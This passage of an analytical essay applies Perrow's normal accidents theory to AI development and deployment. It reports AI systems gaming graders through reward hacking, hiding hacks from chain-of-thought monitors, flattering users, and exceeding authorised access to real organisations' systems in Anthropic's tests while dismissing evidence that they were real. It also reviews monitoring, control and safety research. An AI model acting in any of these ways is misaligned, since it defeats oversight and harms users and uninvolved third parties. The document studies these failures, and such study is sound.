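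However, the connection is easy to break. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced the effect to a few words or digits that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. A developer can also use a teacher from a different model family than the student. Subliminal learning is therefore stronger evidence that unexpected connections exist than that a flaw will spread through any particular company's models.

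### Graders and monitors

Reinforcement learning can involve millions of attempts, too many for people to read, so developers rely on automated graders. The model can learn to exploit any grading mistake. In 2025 OpenAI described a coding agent that found two hacks affecting nearly all of its training environments. If the environments had been independent, the agent would have needed a separate hack for each.

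A natural remedy is to add a monitor, often another AI model, that looks for cheating. It may read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. But if the monitor's verdict affects the score, training also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor that works well early in training may later fail to detect cheating. Models have learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to catch, and to trick a judge by impersonating it.

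This is one of the better illustrations of Perrow's claim that safeguards add new interactions. One way designers can respond, used by Hu and colleagues, is to confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented even some hacks that the monitors could not detect.

A model might also learn a general habit of doing whatever its grader favors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that did not include safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader favored.

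In December 2026, vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This result limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because the work was a project for a training course and Olmo's reinforcement learning may differ from o3's in important ways.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Developers often add variety to make a model more dependable. If the prediction is right, doing so also favors reward seeking, a side effect that developers can now look for.

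### What the tests can reveal

AI developers can't measure a trait until someone writes a test for it, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water in the core. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. A model with that ability could hide incriminating reasoning from a monitor. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet.

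Williams and Yampolskiy add that an instrument that misleads people can be worse than one that only reports a malfunction. They were writing about AI systems that explain their own errors, but the same applies to the chain of thought. When the chain of thought leaves out the real reason for an action, someone who reads it may be more confident in a wrong diagnosis than someone who saw only the action.

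OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this source of information will get worse. The study measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Better pretraining improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and data from other models could improve the second. These are all ordinary parts of making a better model. Both measures are imperfect proxies for whether a monitor will catch harmful behavior, but both suggest that monitoring will become less reliable.

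### How much slack there is

Training is loosely coupled on most of Perrow's criteria, because it tolerates delays and mistakes far better than a runaway reaction does. Staff can pause a run for a week without changing the parameters, or return to a checkpoint, change the data and try again. A checkpoint saved before a mistake doesn't contain that mistake, so this buffer works even if nobody foresaw the problem.

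Using the slack takes money and time, though. A frontier training run occupies thousands of expensive chips, often for months, while competitors keep releasing models. Managers may therefore be reluctant to repeat a run to fix a fault that looks minor.

The developer must also know that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes an error that affected several released models. The company had a policy against scoring a model's chain of thought (CoT), because the model might learn to leave out incriminating reasoning. OpenAI accidentally gave some graders this reasoning while training GPT-5.4 Thinking, several smaller models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. It discovered the error only when it built an automated system to look for such errors.

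OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models. To check, it reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, mostly agrees with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* but explains what the checks could have missed. The faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand of those attempts and received a lower score each time, this would affect only about 15 attempts in a million. That is too few to change the average results, but it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood puts the chance of a harmful effect of this kind at perhaps 3 percent.

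Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of earlier ones, so later models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, each trained partly on the previous one's output. If staff need seven months to find a flaw in the first model, three more models may already have it. Going back to the first model's checkpoint would not repair the later ones, and restarting from it would discard seven months of work.

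Not all of this is tight coupling. Late discovery mostly reflects complexity, because the fault was hard to see rather than too fast to stop. Inheritance is closer to what Perrow meant by tight coupling, since one fault spreads to other parts, but it spreads over months and the developer can interrupt it at each release.

Testing can be more tightly coupled than training. When staff let a model act on its own for many hours with access to real computers, it can do harm within minutes. Restoring an earlier checkpoint of the model does not undo harm to someone else's system. An assessor should therefore rate such tests separately, just as a chemical plant needs separate ratings for normal operation and start-up.

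### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

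The three questions used for Bhopal also apply here. The failures probably interacted. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments separately, and each of the main changes had looked beneficial. One of them added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

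Designers could have foreseen the problem, at least in outline. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, others were already researching related problems, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Yet none of the tests required before release measured it. A test of the finished model could have revealed the problem without anyone having to predict exactly how the changes would combine.

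Some expert testers gave an unclear warning before the release, reporting that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Managers released the update anyway because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The users' approval was misleading, like the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island, because users who enjoy flattery rate it highly, so the fault could improve the ratings. Unlike the operators of an overheating reactor, though, the managers could have safely postponed the launch for a week to investigate.

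The update involved a real interaction, so it fits Perrow's theory more closely than many industrial accidents do. However, the company knew enough to prevent it, so by the standard applied to Bhopal it was a component failure accident, and the component that failed was the review process.

The rollback ended the episode quickly, but it restored the earlier version along with any faults it had. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an opinion piece on a forum, contends that GPT-4o went on to encourage delusions and unhealthy attachment in some users. This is hard to check without comparable figures for other models. If the claim is right, the update exaggerated a fault that the earlier version already had.

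### Google's misplaced penalty

In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Cheng quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the results from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggested hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

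Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and their number also grew by 26 percent. At the start, about 11 would have been silent and 89 open. At the end, 46 of the 126 would have been silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but anyone counting only the open ones would have seen a decline of about a tenth, and anyone tracking the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

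Two safeguards interacted here, because the penalty for cheating made the chain of thought less useful for detecting cheating. But designers had foreseen this. OpenAI had already shown that scoring a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, and had adopted its policy for that reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) likewise presents the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Perrow would probably have called it an incident rather than an accident, because the damage stayed within a small run.

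Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, which exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed it in less than 0.01 percent of the episodes for Opus 4.6. So three leading developers, with different staff and software, made an error that researchers had specifically warned against. This suggests a common weakness in how companies check their training environments rather than an interaction that nobody could have imagined.

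### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Before it releases a model, Anthropic uses fictional targets to test whether the model can break into computers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

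The same outside partner built all four tests. In each one, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is standard for such tests.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had revised that view. Claude Mythos 5 had received considerable evidence that its surroundings were real, but it repeatedly produced reasons to dismiss it. When researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and made the evidence clearer, it still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent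 of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

These failures interacted. The open connection made real harm possible, and the false statement in the instructions gave the model a reason to discount signs of it. The model's reasoning could also have made a safeguard fail. Anthropic later ran a new set of monitors that read the chain of thought, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. The model and the monitor were therefore not two independent checks.

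The partner and Anthropic could have foreseen the open connection. An engineer can check whether a test machine reaches the internet before starting the model, without understanding how the model reasons. The severity of the model's behavior was harder to predict. Earlier models had shown milder forms of it, but Anthropic saw no sign of anything this serious in its checks before release and could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

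Nobody stopped the runs in time, although each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns from the same point, so the stop may have been luck. Anthropic says that the live monitors it has since introduced reliably catch such behavior. Staff therefore failed to stop the runs partly because the company did not yet have the right monitoring in place.

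As at Bhopal, a known barrier would have prevented the harm whatever else went wrong, so these were component failure accidents. That does not explain why the models behaved so recklessly once the barrier was gone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorized actions. Better isolation would not have solved that problem, because the connection was part of the test.

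### Were these ordinary errors?

*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's commentary from the security company Sophos, treats Anthropic's incidents as containment failures. He had said the same about an earlier case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the outcome still depends on the basic security practices of the past three decades.

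The other incidents largely support him. OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy. A program can check whether a grader sees a model's reasoning, and OpenAI now has one. Simply inspecting 100 random episodes would almost certainly have caught Anthropic's larger error, because if 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look normal is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way, because the chance that 100 samples included a faulty episode was at most 1 percent.

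But fixing these errors does not make the process linear. A complex plant can have a simple accident, as at Flixborough, so the incidents are weak evidence for or against complexity. The experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are better evidence of complexity, because they revealed connections that the models' builders had not planned and could not see by inspecting the data.

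The argument about speed is more damaging to the claim that accidents in training are inevitable. Training is complex but too loosely coupled for Perrow's conclusion to follow, which puts it in the same quarter of his chart as universities and research and development firms. Tests in which models act on real computers are more like chemical plants, although isolation and live monitoring can reduce the resemblance. Treating several generations of models as one system makes the process more complex and somewhat more tightly coupled, because flaws can pass from one generation to the next.

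Management partly decides how much slack remains, as Wolf found with refineries. A developer that allows a month between the last test and the release has time to investigate a tester's vague unease, but one that has already announced the release date may have only a few days, even with the same model, graders and checkpoints.

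## Whether AI in use is complex and tightly coupled

After a model is released, the system includes the servers that run it, the software that sends requests to them, and the people who act on the answers. A fault can then reach customers while engineers are still looking for it. An assessor should rate three such systems separately.

The smallest system is one company's model service, where the loss to avoid is a large number of wrong or harmful answers. The next is a team of AI agents, which are models that can use tools to run code, send email or spend money. The loss there is a harmful action that nobody can undo. The largest is an economy in which many businesses rely on the same few models and could all fail together.

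*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires describing the relevant interactions. Most early applications of the theory described AI in general instead.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2023

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) argued that AI systems already met all of Perrow's criteria. They were opaque, because nobody could prove in advance how a neural network would behave or test it in every situation. After an error, it could be unclear whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Maas added that people may not recognize a near miss in an opaque system, so they lose the warnings that operators usually learn from.

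He also considered many AI applications tightly coupled, because they act faster than a person can intervene. His main examples were high-frequency trading, cybersecurity and the battlefield, where anyone who slows down is at a competitive disadvantage. At the extreme, rival military systems might escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening, a "flash war" like the sudden crashes trading algorithms have caused in financial markets.

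Maas claimed that many AI applications may be more accident-prone than nuclear power, but he allowed for exceptions. A biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences can do serious harm, but a court acts on its advice slowly enough for someone to check the results, which helps only if someone does. In health care and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, which may encourage them to share lessons. His claim is therefore strongest for fast, competitive uses.

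Two more applications followed in 2021. Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control* pointed out that models can perform poorly on real data that differs from their training data. Williams and Yampolskiy looked at the larger system around the AI and argued that the harm an AI could do was limited to the power people had given it. They also described a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the equipment they run, could work steadily for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate. During the calm period, the controller received too little varied input to keep its settings accurate. Designers could not predict the problem because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

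Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, reached a different conclusion from Maas. They put current AI in the complex, loosely coupled part of Perrow's chart, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled, for example if a language model were connected to a self-driving car's brakes and steering. They suggested that a screen asking the user to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling.

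The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Maas was thinking mainly of trading and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking of language software. They also measured different things. Bianchi and colleagues counted connections between models, but Perrow's tight coupling means a lack of slack. A single model that controls a car's brakes may have no slack, even though ten connected models have plenty if a person reviews each result. The spread of connected models since 2023 doesn't prove the forecast right, because it also matters whether people still use the confirmation screens.

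### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It runs the models on three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own software adjustments, but customers should get equally good answers from all three.

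| Fault | Cause | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | August 5 to September 4; the fix reached the last platform by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
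| Word selection | A fault in the compiler, which translates software into instructions for the chips | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Late August to September 4 for the Haiku 3.5 model and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 percent of requests.

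About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends so many. If 1 percent are misrouted at random, someone who sends 35 has a 30 percent chance of being affected. The actual errors were clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. As a result, some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

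The third fault's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable word. Different parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, so they could rank different words first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The errors came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

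The faults took weeks to diagnose. Users complained from early August, but their reports looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like a random decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump with a routine change made that day. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults as resolved on September 9. Three days later, staff added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

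Several of Perrow's features of complex systems are easy to find here. Staff had only indirect information about the quality of the answers. Several models shared TPU software, which is a common-mode connection. The workaround and the shortcut were interacting controls, and removing one exposed the fault in the other.

Engineers could have foreseen the routing fault, because a program can check whether each request reaches the right kind of server. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. The compiler fault was harder to foresee, because engineers had studied that part of the software closely and believed they had found the root cause. This fault arose more like a system accident than Bhopal did, although it was probably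 only an incident.

Several things limited the harm. Most requests went to the right servers, and Google's cloud platform misrouted fewer than 0.0004 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers could try again or switch to another model, and engineers could restore earlier software. Some symptoms were also obvious, partly by luck, such as Thai characters in an English sentence. If a fault had made Claude slightly more likely to recommend an unsafe drug dose, the same tests might have missed it and few users would have known to complain.

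A model service like this one is complex but fairly loosely coupled, as long as customers read the answers before acting on them. Taking a month to diagnose a problem would be much more dangerous if customers acted on the answers without reading them.

### Teams of agents

Feeding one model's output into another was unusual when Bianchi and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that by February 2026 some systems of several agents were running on their own for hours. In such a system, one agent might plan a task, a second write the code and a third check it.

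*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents". Each agent sees only part of the task, and a new version of one model can change how the whole team behaves. *EAIR* (2026), on businesses' use of agent teams, cites a study of fifteen risks that arise when agents interact, such as agents conforming to one another's mistakes. In the study, these problems occurred often enough to matter, and existing safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

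The best evidence on how mistakes spread comes from experiments in which researchers plant an error and follow it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that a local error can pass from message to message until the final product is wrong. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, asked how predictable this spread is. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error through six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a debate and a vote, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. An agent might adopt the error, weaken it or correct it.

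Their method multiplies these responses along each path through the team and adds the results. Suppose, in a simplified chain, that each agent passes on 60 percent of the error it receives. After three agents, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, remains. If each agent instead makes the error 20 percent worse, it grows by about 73 percent after three agents. The full version uses matrices because one kind of error can turn into another. A false fact in the input, for example, may lead to an irrelevant answer.

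These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread of errors, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct regression, which did not build its prediction agent by agent, reached 0.47. The method could also identify a weak point in the team. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent at that point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and increased the amount of text the team processed by 16 percent.

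This result counts against the view that interactions between agents can't be understood. If researchers can predict how a team will respond by measuring each agent separately, the team is more linear in Perrow's sense than it looks. But the agents were answering questions, not acting on real computers. The researchers also knew which errors to look for because they had planted them, whereas Perrow is concerned with interactions that nobody thought to measure.

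Adding agents is not always a good safeguard. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents so close and similar that bad behavior spreads quickly among them. In Perrow's terms, this similarity is closer to a common-mode connection than to tight coupling. Suppose three agents vote, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if all three use the same model and make the same mistakes.

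Teams can also fail even when every agent works as designed. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether ordinary events, such as restarting or replacing the software that runs an agent, break agents that otherwise work correctly. For example, an agent that keeps its notes only in temporary memory loses them when it restarts. As with the Mars Polar Lander, making each part more reliable would not prevent such failures.

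### How much slack there is

For a chemical reactor, the most useful measure of coupling was the time the crew had to prevent the loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents inside a developer's own company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. An assessor can break this definition into measures that are easier to check.

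| Measure | One model service | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a fault | Three days for GPT-4o's flattery; weeks for Claude's routing fault | Depends on when someone looks |
| Time to undo it | About a day for GPT-4o; two weeks from the first fix to the last platform for Claude's routing fault | Minutes for a file with a backup; impossible for an email someone has read |
| Share of users on one model | Every customer who receives an update | Possibly every agent on the team |
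| Substitutes | Earlier versions and rival models | A person who still knows how to do the task |
| Actions nobody can undo | Few, until someone acts on an answer | 0.8 percent in Anthropic's sample |

The last figure comes from a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80 percent of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are reassuring but rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often cannot see whether an action is part of a test or whether a person reviews it later.

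Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, they can also accumulate over a long task. If they were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would include at least one 55 percent of the time. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, with some agents taking none and others taking many.

People also supervised harder tasks less. They were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on the most complex. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, which is close to the confirmation screen Bianchi and colleagues had recommended. New users let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40 percent.

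Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching but step in only when necessary. That is a sensible way to supervise work that takes a while and leaves a backup, but it is poor at preventing a single bad action such as sending a mistaken email, which is done before anyone can interrupt.

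Williams and Yampolskiy review organizational research on "practical drift", the gradual separation of daily work from written procedure. Drift usually does no harm in normal conditions, but it may leave people unprepared when an emergency suddenly demands close coordination. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) see similar drift in AI companies and compare it with the events that led to Three Mile Island, the *Challenger* disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They warn that an organization can follow its safety process in full and still have a catastrophe.

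The slack in a company's plans may not exist in practice. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among its main findings that organizations detect incidents too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper. For instance, a company may list a rival model as its substitute without ever having tried to run its business on that model.

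An agent team's place on Perrow's chart therefore depends on how the team is used. A team that drafts code for a person to review is loosely coupled, however many agents it has. If the same team can change a bank's live systems without review, it is tightly coupled, even though the models and the connections between them are the same.

### The outages of November 2026

Across an economy, the share of users on one model matters most, and it is hard to measure. Anthropic says it can see little of the systems its customers build, so even a model's supplier may not know how many hospitals or banks would stop working without the model.

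A run of technology failures in November 2026 drew attention to this kind of dependence. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

- On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. The company traced the problem partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.
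- On November 13, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours.
- On November 16, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for its customers and for people sending them money.
- On November 17, an internal update disrupted Apple's services, a technical problem affected sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

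This list does not prove that the economy has become one tightly coupled system. Each outage had a separate explanation, and the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Reporters were also more likely to notice smaller failures, such as Marriott's, once a few large ones had made the news.

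The NSA's outage was indirectly connected with AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

In this case AI reduced the time system owners had to respond, though it didn't fail and may not even have been part of the system that did. Once a flaw is public, attackers can study the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw, and Google has reported that attackers now use AI to do this. An owner who once had a month to test a patch may have only days, and must then choose between leaving the system open to attack and installing a patch that could break it. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because delay is no longer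 possible, and it affects even organizations that have never bought an AI product.

### The optimistic reply

Perrow once overestimated how tightly the world was coupled. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) quotes his 1999 warning that the date problem in older computers "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". After the failures stayed isolated, he concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that his theory suits single systems with fixed connections, such as a nuclear plant. The links between such systems may be much looser.

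He contrasted two ways of looking at large systems. Engineers tend to see a grid in which each part depends on particular others. Sociologists may see a web of overlapping relationships with many routes to the same goal, including unplanned ones that people discover only when the usual one fails. A company that loses its AI model can turn to a rival's model, older software or its own staff. Any customers who switched models during Claude's faults did much the same. On this view, an economy that uses a lot of AI could still have plenty of slack.

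The web provides that slack only if its routes are really separate. The Y2K date errors were spread across many programs, and owners had years to find and repair them. On July 19, 2024, by contrast, a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers at once in many industries that had little in common except their supplier. Bunk's *The CrowdStrike Outage Shows We Learned the Wrong Lesson from Y2K* describes grounded flights and customers who could not reach their bank accounts. An update to a widely used AI model is more like CrowdStrike's update than the date errors, because it can reach thousands of businesses at the same time and no one knows in advance when to be on guard. Two apparently separate products may also use the same model, so switching from one to the other would not help.

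Perrow did not think the web view changed his advice about the most dangerous systems. The web view concerns what happens between systems, and a nuclear plant can melt down even if the systems around it are resilient.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that new AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. A better model may appear within months, but they expect its effects on the economy to take decades. In the meantime, they expect people and organizations to keep control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of many jobs. Institutions would have time to learn from small failures before they depended on AI for anything critical.

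Anthropic's data gives this argument some support. In early 2026, nearly half of its customers' agent actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But where people adopted agents, they did so quickly. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Software developers may be a special case, because they can test code and restore an earlier version, or they may just be the first to adopt agents in large numbers.

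Even if institutions adopt AI slowly, some failures can still happen quickly. A hospital may take ten years to decide to rely on a model and then receive a faulty update overnight. During gradual adoption, institutions also learn only from the faults they notice. If many lenders used the same model and it slightly underrated one group of applicants, each refusal would look ordinary, and the harm could build up for years without an outage to reveal it.

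Careful adopters also cannot protect people outside their organizations. The companies whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests had no part in those tests and no chance to prepare. Competition has a similar effect, as Maas expected. A bank can postpone its use of AI, but once attackers use AI to exploit new flaws, they determine how much time the bank has to install a patch.

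## What an inevitable accident means in numbers

If an assessor judges that a chemical plant, or a team of AI agents that can change a bank's live systems, is both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow would call a system accident there inevitable. People use "inevitable" to make four different claims.

| Claim | What it requires | Does the theory support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An accident is possible | Failures can combine in a way that gets past the safeguards | Yes |
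| An accident will happen, given unlimited time | The yearly chance does not shrink toward zero too quickly | Only if the system stays much the same |
| An accident is likely within a stated period | The yearly chance is large enough for that period | No, because the theory contains no rate |
| The accident will be catastrophic | Bad luck outside the system as well | No, and Perrow argues that catastrophes are rare |

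Perrow correctly forecast a major nuclear disaster, but we can't use that forecast to estimate the rate of normal accidents, because he classed neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima as a normal accident when he looked back on *Normal Accidents*.

The case for an eventual accident rests on the number of ways failures can combine. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological failure, explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that engineers can ignore a coincidence with billion-to-one odds, but a system with millions of interacting parts may allow billions of such coincidences. If a plant had a billion of them, each with a one-in-a-billion chance in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63 percent. A near-perfect valve might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but no owner can afford parts of that quality everywhere. The argument is sound, but it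 shows only that the chance of an accident is above zero, not how large it is, because nobody knows how many harmful combinations a real plant has.

### From a small chance to a likely accident

If every trial has the same chance p of an accident, and the trials do not affect one another, the chance of getting through n trials safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

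P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A trial can be one training run or one year of operating one plant. The inputs below are invented to show how the formula behaves, not estimates of real risks.

If 1,000 plants each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of at least one accident over 30 years (30,000 plant-years) is about 95 percent. The chance at any single plant over the same period is only 0.3 percent, so its owner can be right to call an accident very unlikely while the regulator of all 1,000 is right to expect one.

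For AI, the formula is more useful in reverse, to find the risk per training run that would produce a given overall risk. If each run has about a 1.4 percent chance of a serious accident, fifty runs have an even chance of at least one. A developer would have trouble distinguishing that per-run risk from zero by experience, because ten runs in a row would go safely 87 percent of the time.

The chance of an accident, p, rarely stays constant. The next table shows the effect if p halves or doubles every ten years at the plants, and if it falls or rises by 5 percent with each training run.

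| | p stays the same | p falls | p rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plants, 30 years | 95% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50 training runs | 50% | 23% | 95% |

Learning can lower p as engineers find and fix faults, but growing hazards can raise it. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says accidents in petrochemical plants had been increasing, apparently because the industry gave its riskiest maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced, poorly trained staff. The industry's safety statistics left out deaths among these workers, so an estimate of p based on those statistics would have been too low. With AI, better tests may lower the risk of each run while more capable models raise it, and the table shows how much depends on which effect is stronger.

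A falling p also undermines the claim that an accident must happen eventually. If p at the 1,000 plants halved every ten years forever, the chance of an accident would never exceed about 86 percent. An accident is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up without limit. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect some risk to remain each year, but owners also replace designs and eventually close every plant.

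Uncertainty about p matters too. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance at each plant is either 1 in 50,000 or 9 in 50,000, with equal odds. The average is still 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of accidents is unchanged, but the chance of at least one in 30 years drops from 95 to 72 percent. If the higher figure is right, the industry will probably have several accidents. Similarly, ten models built from the same flawed base model are closer to one trial than to ten.

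### When safeguards fail together

Safeguards reduce p, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a tank has two safeguards, and each fails 1 time in 100 when the crew needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000.

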